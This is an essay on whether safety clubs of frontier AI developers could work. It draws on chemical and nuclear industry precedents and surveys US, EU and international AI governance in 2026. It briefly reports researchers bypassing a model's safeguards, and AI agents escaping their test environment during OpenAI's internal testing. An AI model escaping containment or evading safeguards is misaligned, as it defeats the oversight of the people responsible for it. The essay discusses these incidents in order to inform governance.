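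By 2002 only 25 percent of Responsible Care's requirements went beyond the law, down from 87 percent in 1988, according to Quality Digest, and critics were calling for independent oversight. From 2005 the association required every member to have an outside auditor certify its compliance. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal government report that credits the study with directly helping to improve the programme.

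The audits do not seem to have changed much. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, followed 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 and compared how accidents changed after 2005 at members' plants and at other companies' plants. They found no significant effect on how often accidents happened or how severe they were. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants over the same years.

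One possible reason is that the codes had never set targets for results. An auditor can confirm that a company has a waste-reduction programme even if the company's waste hasn't fallen. If so, the six companies that agreed in December 2026 to hire safety auditors should decide what an auditor must find before a developer can release a model, and what happens if the developer fails the audit.

Weak companies hiding among strong ones are less of a problem for the Frontier Model Forum than they were for the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, at least for now. Dirtier companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, whereas the Forum's six members scored highest in Wang and colleagues' comparison. The Forum's members could still do less than they promise, since nobody inspects them.

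### What stands behind AI developers in late 2026

No US agency can license a frontier developer. The closest federal policy is President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners.

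All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to The Next Web, an earlier draft proposed a compulsory 90-day review, which Trump rejected in May. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) nevertheless warned that companies could come to feel they had to comply with the voluntary arrangement.

Within ten days, the government had stopped a model by other means. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called officials. The next afternoon, an Anthropic source said, the government gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5.

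When Anthropic did not comply, the government put both models under export controls, which barred every foreign national from using them, including those living in the United States. Anthropic switched the models off for all customers that evening. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the government's action the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was simple and would work on other companies' models. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, thought the government had overreacted. The government relaxed the controls at the end of June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

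The administration next asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to customers the government had approved, and Sam Altman told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" (Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026)). Tom's Hardware reported that Lutnick had warned Altman not to release the model publicly without agencies' approval. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation then tested the model while OpenAI kept experts in Washington to answer questions.

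OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely on 9 July. A source told Axios that the government had approved the release, but a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) disagrees. Its *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls the June restrictions a de facto licensing scheme, and its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* says the administration regularly prevents releases based on unspecified criteria.

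These interventions show that the US government can stop a frontier model within hours. But they are a poor substitute for the NRC, because developers cannot find out in advance how to avoid them. The NSA's tests are classified. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By November the testing centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said this had raised concerns about the centre's independence.

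The government also concentrated on releases, while the worst accident of the summer happened during a developer's internal testing. Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced the wide release of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the Hugging Face breach. The agents involved in the breach escaped from their test environment the next day. The NRC regulates the day-to-day operation of nuclear plants, and an equivalent for AI would have to cover training and testing as well as products.

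State laws in California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish safety plans and report certain incidents, but none requires them to get permission before releasing a model. ARI points out that no existing law requires a developer's precautions to be adequate for the risks.

The European Commission has clearer powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. This is not a licensing system, because developers can release a model without the Commission's approval, but losing access to the EU would hurt any company that sells worldwide. The Commission has yet to use these powers against a frontier developer, and it is unsettled whether they cover internal tests.

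| Power | Is permission needed in advance? | Can officials stop a company? | Can the company know the criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC licence | Yes | Yes. They can shut a plant or revoke its licence. | Yes, from published rules |
| US executive order of June 2026 | No | No | Only partly, because the tests are classified |
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | Not formally | Yes, in practice. Anthropic withdrew two models within hours. | No |
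| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | No | Not by withdrawing a licence | Yes, for what it must publish and report |
| EU AI Act | No | Yes, by restricting access to the EU market | Largely, though its reach over internal tests is disputed |

The EU's legal powers are the closest thing to a licence, though American export controls have worked faster in practice. Neither supports a group of developers the way the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission supports the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, because no government has agreed to treat such a group's standards as evidence of safe practice or to step in when a member ignores them.

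Amazon's report shows how the wrong kind of backstop could discourage sharing. Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose agreement covers jailbreaks. If a developer expects that a weakness known to its peers could lead the government to shut down its product the next day, it has a strong reason not to tell them about it. The NRC and INPO reduced this problem by agreeing on what the NRC would do with INPO's findings. AI developers would need a similar understanding with whichever agency could shut down their models.

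ARI proposes a more predictable power. Named senior officials could halt a dangerous model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Government examiners would also routinely check developers' safety practices. A club could help its members pass those examinations, much as INPO helps plants exceed the NRC's requirements.

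Clubs can sometimes work without a licensing regulator. King argues in the Tuck School of Business article that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, usually with impartial checks. AI developers already face that threat, with several bills in Congress and regulation planned in Australia. It may get companies to join a club, but the same threat did not make Responsible Care's members in the chemical industry improve faster than their competitors.

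### Companies outside the club

Apart from some trade with Canada and Mexico, US nuclear operators compete only with other American electricity producers, because a power plant in China cannot supply the US grid. The NRC licenses every competitor that uses a reactor. If INPO asks its members to spend more on maintenance, no foreign operator can undercut them.

Developers sell AI models over the internet, so one in China can sell to a company in Brazil as easily as one in California can. The best Chinese models are only some months behind the best American ones. If an American club made its members wait three months before each release, some of their customers might switch. A US licensing regulator would have the same problem, because it could block an American developer's release but not a Chinese developer's release of a similar model abroad. The June export controls went further and cut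 off Anthropic's foreign customers from its strongest models, leaving them to find another supplier.

Foreign competition is a stronger objection to delays than to sharing, since a developer can report an exposed password without postponing anything. A leaked report on training methods could still help a Chinese competitor, so a club would have to guard such reports most carefully.

A developer that has published an open model's weights cannot recall the copies, so a regulator would have to intervene before publication. Anthropic, by contrast, could switch off Fable 5 because the model ran on computers that it controlled or rented. A club's follow-up checks would not reach the thousands of people running an open model either. But the company that trained the model still runs its own training and tests, and agents could escape from those as they did from OpenAI's. Most of the lessons of July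 would be as useful to a maker of open models as to OpenAI.

Such companies are often left out when others write the rules. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely excluded from a preview of the White House's testing framework. They may therefore have to meet standards they had no chance to discuss and cannot read.

Some American companies may also stay out by choice. Nvidia and SpaceX are not in the Frontier Model Forum, and Meta is not expected to take part in SAFA's first evaluations. A utility that left INPO would still have to answer to the NRC to run a reactor. An AI company that joins no safety group gives up some useful warnings and a little prestige, but it can still move faster than the members.

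### Sharing across borders

Nuclear operators have cooperated with foreign companies even when their governments were hostile to each other. After the Chernobyl disaster, operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989. Soviet and American operators did not compete for customers, so they could compare mistakes without losing sales. Frontier AI developers in the United States and China are commercial rivals as well as political ones.

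Three international efforts in the autumn of 2026 dealt with AI incidents, and none yet resembles INPO's exchange. In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November, six countries and ten companies promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. But the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and the text sets no deadlines, as The Next Web reported in November. A signatory could therefore send an alert two months after an incident and still comply.

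Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made a more practical proposal on 28 October, at an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), Wong wants interested countries to agree on common incident categories, decide what information to share, and test a secure way to exchange it. The proposal follows the example of aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes.

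Wong noted that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also run into failures. Many of those failures are too minor to trigger a legal duty to report, so Wong proposed a pilot to collect reports of them. The pilot could find problems that a developers' club would miss, and small countries with no frontier developer could contribute. Its value will depend on whether the countries where most frontier models are built take part.

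The United States and China have discussed a direct channel for AI incidents. The US announced the channel and a dialogue on AI after a summit in September, Axios reported that month. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. A channel between governments could help if an agent from one country broke into a hospital or power grid in the other, because each side would know whom to call and might be less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. It would do little to help an engineer in Shanghai who needs to know how OpenAI's sandbox failed, unless the governments passed technical lessons on to their companies.

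### How much a partial club helps

When only some developers join, helping one another prevent accidents still makes the world a little safer, even if nobody else adopts their improvements. An agreement to slow down is different because outsiders can catch up, and the members may then abandon it.

Suppose there are eight frontier developers, each with a 2 percent chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, and that membership of a good club halves a company's risk. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats accidents at different companies as independent. With no club, the chance of at least one accident in the year is

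1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 14.9 percent

If five of the eight join, it falls to

1 − (0.99⁵ × 0.98³) ≈ 10.5 percent

If all eight companies join, it falls to about 7.7 percent. The partial club therefore achieves about three-fifths of the reduction that a full club would, which is roughly its share of the companies.

The result is worse if the outsiders are the most dangerous companies. With a 4 percent risk at each of the three that stay out, the five members can cut the total risk only from 20.0 to 15.9 percent. Members would spend money on safety and still face a large chance that another company's accident would lead to new rules for all of them. They would have good reason to support a law that also covered the outsiders, at least in their own country.

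The example also assumes that joining a club reduces a company's risk. Evidence from the chemical industry suggests that a club without sanctions might leave its members' risk at 2 percent, however many join. It could also do harm if governments took membership as proof of safety and chose not to regulate members. A partial club that inspected its five members and published whether they had fixed known faults would probably be more useful than a worldwide one that only asked companies to sign a statement.

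Members can also help outsiders without admitting them. INPO keeps its reports private, partly because every US operator already receives them, but an AI club that did the same would leave out the companies it most needs to reach. Once members had fixed a fault, the club could instead publish the general lesson. Developers in China and makers of open models can already use OpenAI's public account of the Hugging Face breach to check their own test environments.
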